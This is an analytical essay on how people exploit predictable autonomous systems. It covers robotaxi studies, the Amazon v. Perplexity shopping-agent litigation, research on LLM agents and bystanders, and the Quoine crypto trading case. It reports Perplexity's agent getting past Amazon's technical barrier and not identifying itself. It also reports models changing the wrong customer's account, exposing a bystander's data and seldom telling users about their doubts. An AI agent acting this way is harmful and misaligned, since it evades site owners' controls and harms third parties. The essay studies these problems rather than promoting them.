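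*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an online game in which people could discover by playing that a self-driving car would back down. Each of 55 people drove across a one-lane bridge 20 times while the self-driving car came the other way. Whichever car started closer had the right of way. If the person drove onto the bridge out of turn, the self-driving car would reverse off it. Each crossing paid 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds it took.

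About 85% of people took advantage of the car at least once. In the group where the car never retaliated, all 16 people who did it once did it again. Only 32% of that whole group later described their own driving as fair, so most of them didn't think they were entitled to go first, but that didn't stop them. People would probably show more restraint on a real road, because nobody risks an injury in an online game.

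### What drivers say and what they do

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 18 men drove their own cars near a Toyota Prius on a quiet Dutch road. The same professional drove the Prius every time, but on some runs it carried a fake laser sensor and a sticker that read "Self-driving". As the Prius approached a junction, each participant lowered a hand to show the last moment he would pull out in front of it. The men indicated significantly smaller gaps when the car seemed automated. For safety reasons none of them pulled out, so this is evidence only of what they intended.

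When the men overtook the Prius, they moved back in front of it sooner if it seemed automated. After reading a note that described the car as very safe, they left an average of 1.3 seconds between the two cars, compared with 1.7 seconds in runs without the note. They did not follow it more closely. The researchers point out that the car behind has to keep a safe distance, which meant the Prius after it was overtaken and the men's car when they were following. The men thus left less room only when they could rely on the Prius to adjust the gap. Most of them worked in science or engineering, so other drivers might be less trusting.

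Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for similar behaviour in recordings made by Waymo's cars on public roads. They found 706 cases of human drivers cutting in front of a Waymo and 3,172 of human drivers cutting in front of each other. The median gap was 7.6 m in front of Waymos and 9.6 m in front of human drivers.

Some details point to more innocent explanations for this apparent exploitation. Gaps under 5 m, the riskiest kind, were rarer in front of Waymos, at 9% compared with 14%. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were also typically going 7 km/h faster than it, compared with 4 km/h in the other cases, and a driver pulling away more quickly can safely move into a smaller gap. The difference in gaps remained when the researchers compared cases in which the car behind was going at similar speeds, but they did not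 match cases by how much faster the driver cutting in was going. They also acknowledge that they couldn't observe what drivers intended, and that Waymo's longer following distances may make it easier to cut in.

Even if some drivers were taking advantage, each cut-in affected the Waymo's passenger very little. The car slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h over the next two seconds, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers.

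### When the aim is to stop the car

Other people obstruct robotaxis for reasons other than getting somewhere faster. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that a man in Denver has been pulling in front of Waymos, trapping them with cones and throwing eggs at them. He did this seven times in October, and Waymo put its losses at about $2,000. The cars treat cones as marking places they must not enter, so the man knew that cones would hold them.

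This kind of obstruction can be far worse for the user than a few seconds' delay. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes a passenger left helpless and in serious danger while vandals attacked a Waymo. A human driver might have found a way out.

We can't tell from these reports how common such attacks are, but they show that a person can use a sensible rule against a car that obeys it. Waymo couldn't reasonably respond by making its cars ignore cones, because the cars have already caused trouble by driving into closed freeway lanes.

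### Threatening not to yield

If pedestrians wait for human drivers because a few are dangerous, a self-driving car could in principle make them wait by being slightly dangerous too. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) develops a model of this kind, called sequential chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross, and at each step they simultaneously choose to go slow or fast. Going slow loses time, but arriving together is much worse for both.

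In this model, the best strategy is for each side to become more likely to yield as the two get closer, but never certain to. Once one slows down and the other doesn't, the contest is over and the faster one goes first. The remaining chance that the car won't yield deters pedestrians, as the possibility of a drunk driver does.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) was the first test of the model with a real vehicle. Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of it 20 times, while a person aboard could cut the power. Pedestrians became more likely to yield as they approached, much as the model predicts. They went first in 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle in the rest, although the researchers had adjusted its starting position after each crossing to keep the contests close.

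The vehicle moved at only 0.2 m/s, and the pedestrians had to take small steps. The model fitted their behaviour best when it treated a collision as being only as bad as losing three seconds, a value nobody would accept for a real road accident. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been avoiding the discomfort of having the vehicle so close. The person aboard had to make three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said they had been testing that person on purpose. They also said they would have been less aggressive if they couldn't count on somebody to stop the vehicle, which supports the objection.

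A deliberate risk of collision would be very hard to justify. In the crosswalk example, the car would have to hit more than 0.5% of the people who stepped out to deter pedestrians from doing so. Nobody would be hurt if this deterred everyone, but small children, drunk people and visitors who had never heard of the policy would still step out. The car would hit at least 50 of every 10,000 of them, and saving passengers a few seconds can't be worth that many collisions.

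A car could make a milder threat by coming uncomfortably close to pedestrians, which Camara and Fox note drivers already do to make them yield. If the pedestrian's loss from a fright is 20 instead of 1,000, the threshold rises to 5 ÷ 25, or 20%, so the car would have to frighten at least one in five people who stepped out. It would also have less room to correct a mistake, and some of the people it frightened would be old or unsteady on their feet.

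Both kinds of threat work by leaving people unsure what the car will do, so they sacrifice predictability. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether automated vehicles should vary their behaviour a little to discourage exploitation. But that variation would also make planning harder for people who never tried to take advantage.

### Being firm without being dangerous

Another group in the bridge game met a car that retaliated predictably. If a person drove onto the bridge out of turn, the car went first in the next round and blocked the bridge for 18 seconds, sounding its horn throughout. The delay limited the person's pay to two cents. Of the 31 people who took advantage of this car, 17 did so again, compared with all 16 in the group without retaliation. Cooper and colleagues found informally that people did not understand the car's behaviour without the horn, though the experiment doesn't separate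 the effect of the horn from that of the delay.

This car threatened to delay people without endangering them. It responded to the same conduct the same way every time, so anyone who had met it once could predict its response. But on a real street, the retaliation would also delay the car's own passenger and everyone behind it. Only later passengers would benefit, and only if the same driver met that car again or knew that the whole fleet behaved alike. Drivers who hadn't seen the original offence wouldn't know why a taxi was crawling across a bridge and blaring its horn.

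A simpler way for the car to be firm is to go promptly when its turn comes, as Waymo's more assertive cars may now do. This should reduce the number of drivers who push ahead because they think a hesitating car is letting them through. It works less well against a pedestrian who is already in the road, because the pedestrian knows the car has to brake.

### Enforcement, and who gains from easier crossing

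Police can deter people from crossing in front of the car without making the car any less safe. In the virtual pizza deliveries, an officer's presence cut the estimated chance of crossing from 38% to 16%, even though the officer caught people only half the time. On urgent deliveries, crossing early earned two points, or nothing if the person was caught, and waiting earned one. With an officer present, crossing early therefore earned one point on average, the same as waiting.

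The presence of a mother and child waiting at the kerb made no difference overall to the estimated chance of crossing, which was 39%. But in the trials with a similar risk of a crash, their presence lowered the chance of crossing in front of human drivers by 19 percentage points and had almost no effect on crossing in front of automated vehicles. Şahin and colleagues suggest that people became more cautious around human drivers but still relied on the automated vehicles to stop. Most participants said afterwards that in real traffic they would generally obey the rules in front of children.

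Enforcement seems the right response to the man with the cones, since the cars were correct to stop. Local prosecutors declined to charge him because he had caused no damage, but they were looking for another legal way to stop him. Using the police against ordinary pedestrians is harder to defend. Millard-Ball mentions fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter enforcement against jaywalkers as one way to keep traffic moving, but he also suggests giving busy streets over to pedestrians.

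His alternative has considerable merit. Where pedestrians have the right of way but give it up out of fear, a car that always yields only gives them what they were owed. Its passenger loses time, but had no claim to it. The drivers in the bridge game, by contrast, took a turn that belonged to someone else.

Even where nobody has a clear right, easier crossing may do more good than harm. Suppose ten pedestrians each save 20 seconds by stepping out in front of the late passenger's taxi, and each holds it up for eight seconds. The pedestrians save 200 seconds in total and the passenger loses 80. But if five other cars, each carrying one person, are stuck behind the taxi, the people in the six vehicles lose 480 seconds in total. Always yielding could therefore work well on a quiet shopping street but badly on a main road.

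### Predictable but not submissive

A car that yields to everyone and a car that yields only when the rules require it or to avoid a collision are equally predictable to someone who knows their policies, but that person can safely take the right of way only from the first. The objection that people take advantage of predictable machines is therefore mostly an argument against always yielding. Predictability itself can be costly when others can profit from knowing someone's next move, which is why traders hide their intentions, but a pedestrian who knows that a taxi will take its turn gains no power over it.

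A developer who wants a taxi to take its turn should not use an empty road as the baseline for measuring courtesy, because that baseline favours giving way.

No acceptable design can completely prevent people from taking advantage of a predictable machine. A robotaxi must stop for a person in its path, and anyone willing to stand there can use this to stop it. A less predictable car would still have to stop, so it would not protect the passenger any better.

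## What may websites and strangers online expect of a user's agent?

People can usually recognise a robotaxi by the sensors on its roof, and they can see it slow down. The owner of an online shop has less evidence, because a visit reaches the shop as a series of requests for pages and images. The owner has to work out from these whether a person or a program is choosing what to click.

Website owners care how agents behave because they plan for human visitors. They expect most visitors to look at a modest number of pages, notice some of the advertisements, and mean it when they place an order. An agent that shops for its user may break some of these expectations without doing anything the user would object to.

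### How website owners recognise their visitors

Speed is the simplest evidence of whether a visitor is a person or a program. People pause to read, scroll back and make typing mistakes, so a visitor who opens 50 pages in a second is almost certainly a program.

Software also identifies itself to websites by sending a user-agent string with each request. This label usually names a browser and its version, but the sender writes it, so a site owner who reads "Chrome" can't tell from the label alone whether the software is Chrome.

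Site owners also publish instructions. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a site that automated programs should avoid. It is meant for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for uses such as search engines. A site's terms of service can go further and forbid automated shopping.

A signed request is harder to fake. The company behind an agent signs each request with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which the site uses to confirm which company sent the request.

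| Evidence | What an agent in the user's own browser can do |
|---|---|
| Human pace | Pause between clicks |
| User-agent string | Send the browser's ordinary label |
| robots.txt | Ignore it, as browsers do |
| Terms of service | Break them, at some legal risk to the user or the developer |
| Signed requests | Leave its requests unsigned, as people's browsers do |

An agent of this kind is especially hard to spot because it uses the same internet connection and logged-in account as the person it works for. Even without slowing down on purpose, it may be no faster than a person if it has to send a screenshot to a distant server and wait for an instruction before each click.

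Signatures help honest agents prove who they are, but they also make agents that don't sign look more human. Suppose that 100 of a shop's 1,000 visits come from agents. If none of those visits are signed, any given visit has a 10% chance of coming from an agent. If 80 are signed, agents account for 20 of the 920 unsigned visits, so an unsigned visit has only a 2.2% chance of coming from an agent.

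Technical standards describe how an agent can identify itself but do not require it to. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the web's standards, published one for robots.txt in 2022 and one for signing web requests in 2024. In 2025 it set up a group to adapt signatures to bots and agents. A site that wants to insist on identification has to rely on its own terms, its own barriers or the courts.

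### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon tried all of these against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser carries them out. Amazon's servers communicate only with the browser.

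Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products into its store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued on 4 November.

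According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the judge found Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not Amazon's customers had permitted the assistant to use their accounts. Ticong's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using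 agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and told it to destroy the data it had obtained that way. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

#### Why the appeals court disagreed

The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August 2026. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

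The district judge had focused on whether Amazon authorised the access, but the appeals judges focused on who accessed its computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and they took "whoever" to mean a person. The assistant is a tool, so it can't access anything in the legal sense. Perplexity is a company, which the law treats as a person, but its servers never communicated with Amazon's. So the person accessing Amazon's computers was the user, whose browser sent every request.

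The judges had to explain why an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, came out differently. In that case, the Ninth Circuit had held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA for causing messages to appear on Facebook. The judges pointed out that the company's own systems had caused those messages to be sent directly, without passing through a user's computer.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's interpretation, people might have committed a crime merely by using an AI browser to shop. The Californian claim failed for much the same reason as the federal one.

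A court deciding on an injunction also weighs the harm each side would suffer. Amazon argued that the assistant might not pick the best price or product for the user. The judges found this argument weak and abstract, and Amazon's security concerns did not convince them. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

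#### What the ruling left open

The reasoning depends heavily on the route the messages take. If Perplexity had run the browser on its own servers and logged in to Amazon from there, the shopper would have typed the same request and received the same kettle, and Amazon would have been no better able to tell who was visiting. But Perplexity's machines would have been communicating with Amazon's, and the judges said that this, or greater autonomy by the agent, might change the result. The legal test therefore does not track what the website owner can predict.

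The judges also did not decide whether a customer's permission outweighs a site's refusal. They did not need to, because they had found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

Several other questions remain:

- **Perplexity's liability under other laws.** The ruling covers only the two anti-hacking laws, and at an early stage of the case. A site may still sue for breach of contract or under the law of torts. Ropes & Gray give a precedent. The data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn, but a district court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and it ended up with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against it.
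- **The user's liability.** If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may be the one who breaks its terms. The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.
- **How much help a developer can give.** In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated a company that supplied ticket brokers with buying software. Goldman suggests that a software provider may become the legally relevant actor once it does enough to help its users, though nobody knows yet where that line is.

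Yona (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out and left the August ruling in place.

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. A factual dispute could matter a good deal because so much depended on how Comet communicates.

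The same weekend, Amazon began to block Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had just launched. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. This time Amazon did not wait for a court. It showed people who sent Muse shopping a pop-up saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to.

### The case for each side

The argument for Perplexity starts with users' freedom to choose their tools. People already let software fill in forms, block advertisements and remember passwords. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which filed a brief in the case, argues that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers who make helpful tools. If a shop could forbid any browser it disliked, customers would have to check every site's terms before using it. People with poor eyesight or little time might lose the most, because an agent may be their only practical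 way to compare 40 kettles.

Amazon is also an interested party. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. Amazon's objections may still be valid, but a shop that earns money from what customers see before checkout has a reason to keep out even agents that behave perfectly.

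Amazon's best argument is that a website owner needs to know who is visiting to protect everyone who uses the site. An agent that misreads a page could place the same mistaken order for thousands of customers in an afternoon. A shop that can tell which orders came from that agent can pause them and contact the agent's developer. Otherwise, the shop sees thousands of apparently unconnected people making the same odd purchase. MLex (2026) reports that Amazon, in its request for a rehearing, argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against what agents might do.

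Amazon also compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair where the app takes orders in its own name and the restaurant has to deal with the app's drivers and refunds. It is weaker for a browser assistant, because the shop still has the same customer, account and delivery address.

Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. If Amazon is right about the login details, that is a serious security problem, but Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. This may well be true, but it mainly harms Amazon, or a user who can stop using the agent.

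Much of the difficulty comes from treating identification and permission as one question. Perplexity had a good reason not to label its assistant, since the label would have let Amazon block it, but Amazon had a good reason to want labels even on agents it was willing to admit. A rule that required agents to identify themselves, and allowed sites to exclude them only for specific reasons such as fraud, would give Amazon most of the information it needs without letting it block its customers' software at will. The weakness of this rule is that Amazon would probably be the first to judge whether its reason for excluding an agent was good enough.

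By September 2025 Amazon had firm expectations about the Comet assistant, both empirical (it would visit Amazon's store) and normative (it should not). But Amazon had no reliable way to tell which visits were Comet's, so it couldn't adjust to them one by one.

### Strangers who deal with an agent

Amazon has engineers and lawyers to find out who is visiting its site, but a restaurant owner who receives a booking or a person selling a bicycle usually has neither. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that computer scientists have mostly thought about the agent and whoever gives it a goal, and have neglected the people the agent deals with. Developers train models to be honest, but haven't yet trained them to tell third parties that an AI is acting, or for whom.

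For ordinary purchases, Riedl and Desai think existing systems solve much of this problem. A shop needs little more than a card and the bank's guarantee of payment. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the bank can often reverse the charge. They mention a real case in which a shopping agent paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. The grocer would have seen a normal order from a customer who could pay.

But if the grocer has already packed and delivered the eggs, reversing the charge may shift some of the cost of the mistake to the grocer, who had good reason to think somebody wanted them.

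The gap is wider where an agent can make commitments before anyone checks a payment card. Some bots book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. If nobody buys a reservation, the table stays empty, and the restaurant may not know whom to charge. Riedl and Desai point out that a restaurant may want to block these bots but still accept an agent that books for a real diner.

That example shows why it isn't always enough for an agent to disclose that it is an AI. Suppose agents book 20 tables for Friday. Ten work for diners, who don't show up 5% of the time, and ten work for resellers, whose tables stay empty 30% of the time.

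| What the restaurant knows | What it can do | Expected empty tables among those it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep all 20 bookings | 3.5 |
| All 20 came from software | Keep all 20, or refuse all 20 and lose ten real parties | 3.5 or none |
| Whom each agent works for | Keep the ten diners' bookings | 0.5 |

It helps the restaurant to know whom the agent is booking for. A reseller's agent could lie about this, so the restaurant might still want a deposit.

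The fact that an AI is acting matters more in a conversation. A person selling a bicycle who thinks they are haggling with a student may hurry to reply, feel rude about refusing, or take £20 off the price out of sympathy. If they knew they were negotiating with software that was sending the same message to 30 other sellers, they would probably expect different things of it. An agent can prevent this misunderstanding by saying in its first message that it is an AI writing on behalf of a buyer. It doesn't have to reveal the buyer's highest price.

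Disclosing that it is an agent can put the user at a disadvantage. The drivers who pulled in sooner in front of a Prius when it seemed automated were responding to a kind of label, and some sellers may likewise be less patient with an agent than with a person. Users therefore have a reason to prefer that their agents not disclose, so leaving the choice to each user is unlikely to produce much disclosure.

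### Strangers who never meet the agent

Disclosure can't help people who have no contact with the agent. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. If two customers have that name, the agent may cancel the wrong customer's flight. That customer is a bystander who won't know the conversation took place.

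The researchers tested 36 AI models on 16 tasks of this kind, each involving an action the model couldn't undo. They varied what the model saw when it searched for the record.

| What the search returned | Runs in which the model acted |
|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% |
| One of two matching records, with no hint of the other | 79% |
| One of two, with a note that two records matched | 54% |
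| Both records | 20% |

The third row is the most worrying because these models had the information that a second record existed, and in more than half of the runs they still acted on the one in front of them. Three of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI never acted when the search counted or listed the second record, but they acted in 93% to 100% of runs when the search result didn't indicate that it existed. Being more careful would not have helped them much there, since the result looked just like one with a single match.

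Zhao and colleagues ran a more realistic test using tau-bench, a benchmark in which a model handles customer service for a shop. Its search tool returns the first customer with a given name and zip code, which never caused trouble in the original tasks because no two customers shared both. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code and ran 87 tasks with each of 13 models.

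When the other customer came first in the shop's records, the models changed that customer's account or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations, usually without first questioning whether they had the right customer. They also revealed some of that person's data in over 90% of conversations. Two of the newest models changed the wrong account about one time in five. None of this happened when the other customer came second.

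The researchers then compared several search designs. In the runs below, the user knew their own street address and would give it if asked. The rates are averages over both orders of the two customers, except in the last row.

| Search tool | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data revealed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returns every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
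| Returns every match with part of the street hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returns nothing until the user's street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

When only one customer had that name, the models completed 66.0% of tasks, so the street check protected the bystander without measurably hurting the user. Hiding part of the street worked less well than it appears from the table, because the models often read the options aloud to find out which customer they were serving. In almost two thirds of the relevant conversations, they named the other customer's street.

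These rates are weak evidence of how often such mix-ups happen in real shops, because the researchers created the clash on purpose. Few customers share both a name and a zip code, and a real shop would normally ask for a password. Even the street check would let in anyone who knew the address. The experiment is better evidence about where to put a safeguard. The company that built the search tool was in the best position to prevent the mistake, because the user couldn't foresee it, the other customer wasn't there, and the model often had no sign that anything was wrong.

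This kind of harm can also occur without mistaken identity. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), AI agents did favours for each other in shared software projects. On tasks designed to contain a trap, 43.7% of the completed favours harmed an absent team.

#### Finding out and objecting

When a model could undo an action, it could at least have told someone about the doubt. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 13 models. Twelve acted after learning that a second record matched, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the doubt to the user in no more than half of those runs. A warning would have let the user pass it on or reverse the cancellation. Without one, the other Sophia Silva has to notice the cancellation herself.

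Developers seldom describe how a third party affected by an agent could find out or object. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Thirty clearly showed effects on third parties, but only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action's effects, and only one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action and have somebody review it. That document was about contestable AI in general, not a working agent.

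One person did the coding, and the researchers chose documents that had plenty of technical detail, so the exact counts deserve little weight. Companies may also have complaint procedures that they don't describe in public, but these are not much use to outsiders who can't find them. Many of the documents did describe detailed logs of an agent's actions, which help its developers fix faults. But a stranger whose booking has vanished can't see the log and may not know that an agent was involved.

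Open-source software is a partial exception. Volunteers maintain much of it in public, and an outsider who wants to change the code normally submits a proposal, known as a pull request, for them to accept or refuse. If an agent submits one, the maintainers can read every changed line before it takes effect. But an agent can produce a 2,000-line proposal in minutes, and a volunteer may need an evening to check it. A good record of the changes doesn't make up for that time, and Shi and DiFranzo note that such records rarely come with any remedy for people affected outside the review itself.

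### How far the comparison with traffic holds

The comparison with traffic works best for people who can observe an agent and respond to it. A shop owner who sees a labelled agent put six kettles in a basket can respond before the order ships, much as a driver can respond to a robotaxi's indicator. A label that arrives after the order has shipped comes too late for that.

The comparison with robotaxis works less well when the bystander owns the place. A driver can't ban robotaxis from the road, and neither the driver nor the taxi company writes the traffic rules. Amazon writes the terms for its own store, competes with some of its visitors and can shut them out. An agent has less reason to meet an expectation that Amazon created for its own benefit than one that all road users share, although Amazon's interest in preventing fraud is as legitimate as a driver's interest in not being hit.

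Disguise is also much easier online. A robotaxi can't pass for a family car, but Comet could reach Amazon looking like any other browser. When it did, Amazon built a barrier, and Perplexity found a way around it within a day. If this continues, sites will probably treat all visitors with more suspicion, and people who have never used an agent will spend more time proving they are human.

The comparison with traffic does not hold for the other Sophia Silva. All the measures of surprise in traffic assume an onlooker who watches the agent and updates a forecast. She has no forecast about the agent and believes only that her seat will still be there. If she gave its disappearance a probability of one in 1,000, the surprisal is about ten bits, but she is surprised only at the airport, days after the cancellation. A driver who is startled by a robotaxi can at least brake. Predictable behaviour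 does not help her if the agent still cancels her flight. She needs the airline to prevent the mistake or tell her about it in time. Shi and DiFranzo suggest what such a message might contain: what happened to her booking, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible, and how to get it corrected.

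## Whom does predictability help in markets?

Unlike the other Sophia Silva, who never agreed to deal with an agent, people who trade on an electronic exchange know that software does much of the trading, and they accept the exchange's rules in advance. But they usually can't tell what a particular program will do, and some of them would lose money if others could predict it. A wholesaler wants a shop's agent to pay for what it orders, but would also like to know the highest price the agent will accept, and that knowledge would cost the shop money. If two shops can each forecast how the other will respond to a price cut, both may charge their customers more.

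### Ether at 250 times the market price

On 19 April 2017, software belonging to the trading company B2C2 sold about 309 ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the going rate, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) explains how several programs together produced this price, although only one had broken down.

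That program belonged to Quoine and was the exchange's main market-maker, meaning that it continually offered to buy and sell so that other traders had somebody to deal with. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to the program. It could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders for ether. Over the next six days the order book, the list of outstanding offers, gradually emptied. Then events moved quickly:

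1. The exchange's software checked whether two traders who had borrowed ether could afford to buy it back at the prices in the order book.
2. With so few offers left, buying it back looked ruinously expensive, so the software concluded that they might not be able to repay.
3. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, working its way up through dearer and dearer offers.
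4. B2C2's software normally worked out its price from the 20 best offers. It now had too few to work with, and fell back on a price its programmer had set in advance, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04.

A thin order book can create a loss. In an invented example, a trader borrows 100 ether when the price is 0.04 bitcoin. If 100 ether are on offer at 0.04, the trader can buy them back for 4 bitcoin and lose nothing. If only 50 are on offer at that price and the next 50 cost 0.4 each, buying back all 100 costs 22 bitcoin. The software records a loss of 18 bitcoin, even though ether still costs 0.04 everywhere else.

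The two traders bore the loss first, but their accounts didn't hold enough bitcoin to cover it. Quoine passed the loss to B2C2 by reversing the trades, then became liable when it lost the case. The first unexpected event was an absence of orders, which no trader would have noticed as quickly as a strange order.

B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same output. Anyone who had read the code could have forecast the price of 10 bitcoin, but the traders on the other side had no access to the code.

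#### Whose knowledge counted?

Quoine argued that the two traders had mistakenly believed they would pay close to the market rate when they bought. A court can sometimes undo a contract if one side made a serious mistake and the other side knew about it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until they were over.

The majority of the judges therefore examined what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew between writing the software and the trades. They asked whether he knew that only somebody making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. They answered no to both questions. He mainly wanted to keep the software running when the order book was empty, and to protect B2C2 if something odd happened. To foresee these trades, he would have had to predict "a perfect storm of events".

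They also refused to ask what the parties would have agreed to in person. The traders had chosen to deal through software without keeping a right to review each contract, and under the exchange's terms a filled order was irreversible. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. Boonen had largely answered that question the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Nobody had suggested that reversing the trades would harm B2C2 or anyone else, so Mance would have allowed it.

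Under the majority's rule, a trader who sells ether and spends the bitcoin an hour later can be fairly sure that the sale will stand. Mance's rule instead protects the expectation that nobody will have to pay an absurd price. His rule seems fairer in this case, because B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. But it would be harder to apply to a price 30% above the market rate, which might be an error or just a bad deal.

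### A rule for unexpected actions

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws that countries can adopt as their own. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system for some purpose answers for its actions as their own, even if the outcome was unexpected. Article 8, which countries can leave out, makes an exception. The other party can't rely on an action if both of these conditions hold:

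- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or ought to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Article 8 gives legal weight to what a counterparty could reasonably have predicted. If a household's agent orders 4,000 kettles instead of four, the shop ought to realise that something has gone wrong, so it probably couldn't insist on payment. If the agent orders six instead of four, the shop has no reason to suspect a mistake and can hold the household to the sale. The airline that sold a ticket to Japan to the agent shopping for cheesecake supplies could likewise keep the sale, because people buy expensive tickets every day.

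The first condition may become harder to meet over time. UNCITRAL's guide explains that the article is mainly for AI systems, which are often unpredictable by nature. But once people know that shopping agents sometimes add zeros to an order, a user can hardly claim that such an error was unforeseeable.

The article's conditions don't clearly settle the Quoine case. The two traders could hardly have expected to buy ether at 250 times the market rate, so the first condition seems to hold. The second is harder to judge, because B2C2 had no idea at the time of the trades but understood at once the next morning, and the article doesn't specify when the other party must have known. The parties can also agree to different rules, and the exchange's term about irreversible orders might have counted as one.

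Counterparties act on what an agent has agreed, so timing matters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that after an agent makes a deal its user never authorised, the other side may ship goods, set aside stock or commit its own subcontractors. Such a deal can occur because the user's message withdrawing permission arrived too late, or because two agents understood the same word differently. If one agent means 100 bottles and the other means 100 crates, both may report a successful deal.

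Few businesses can rely on article 8 yet. MLex reported in August 2025 that the European Commission was considering whether to incorporate the model law into EU law or use softer tools such as voluntary contract terms. The European Law Institute is working on such terms for businesses, but *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft that the institute has not approved.

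### Why large buyers hide their plans

The two traders on Quoine's exchange would have benefited from knowing B2C2's fallback price. But if other traders know what a large buyer will do next, they can profit at its expense.

Suppose a pension fund's trading agent wants to buy 4,000 shares. Sellers currently offer 1,000 shares at each of £10.00, £10.10, £10.20 and £10.30. If the agent buys 1,000 and waits an hour, new sellers arrive and offer another 1,000 at £10.00, unless they have worked out that the agent plans to buy more.

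| How the agent buys | What it pays | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 1,000 shares at each of the four prices | £40,600 |
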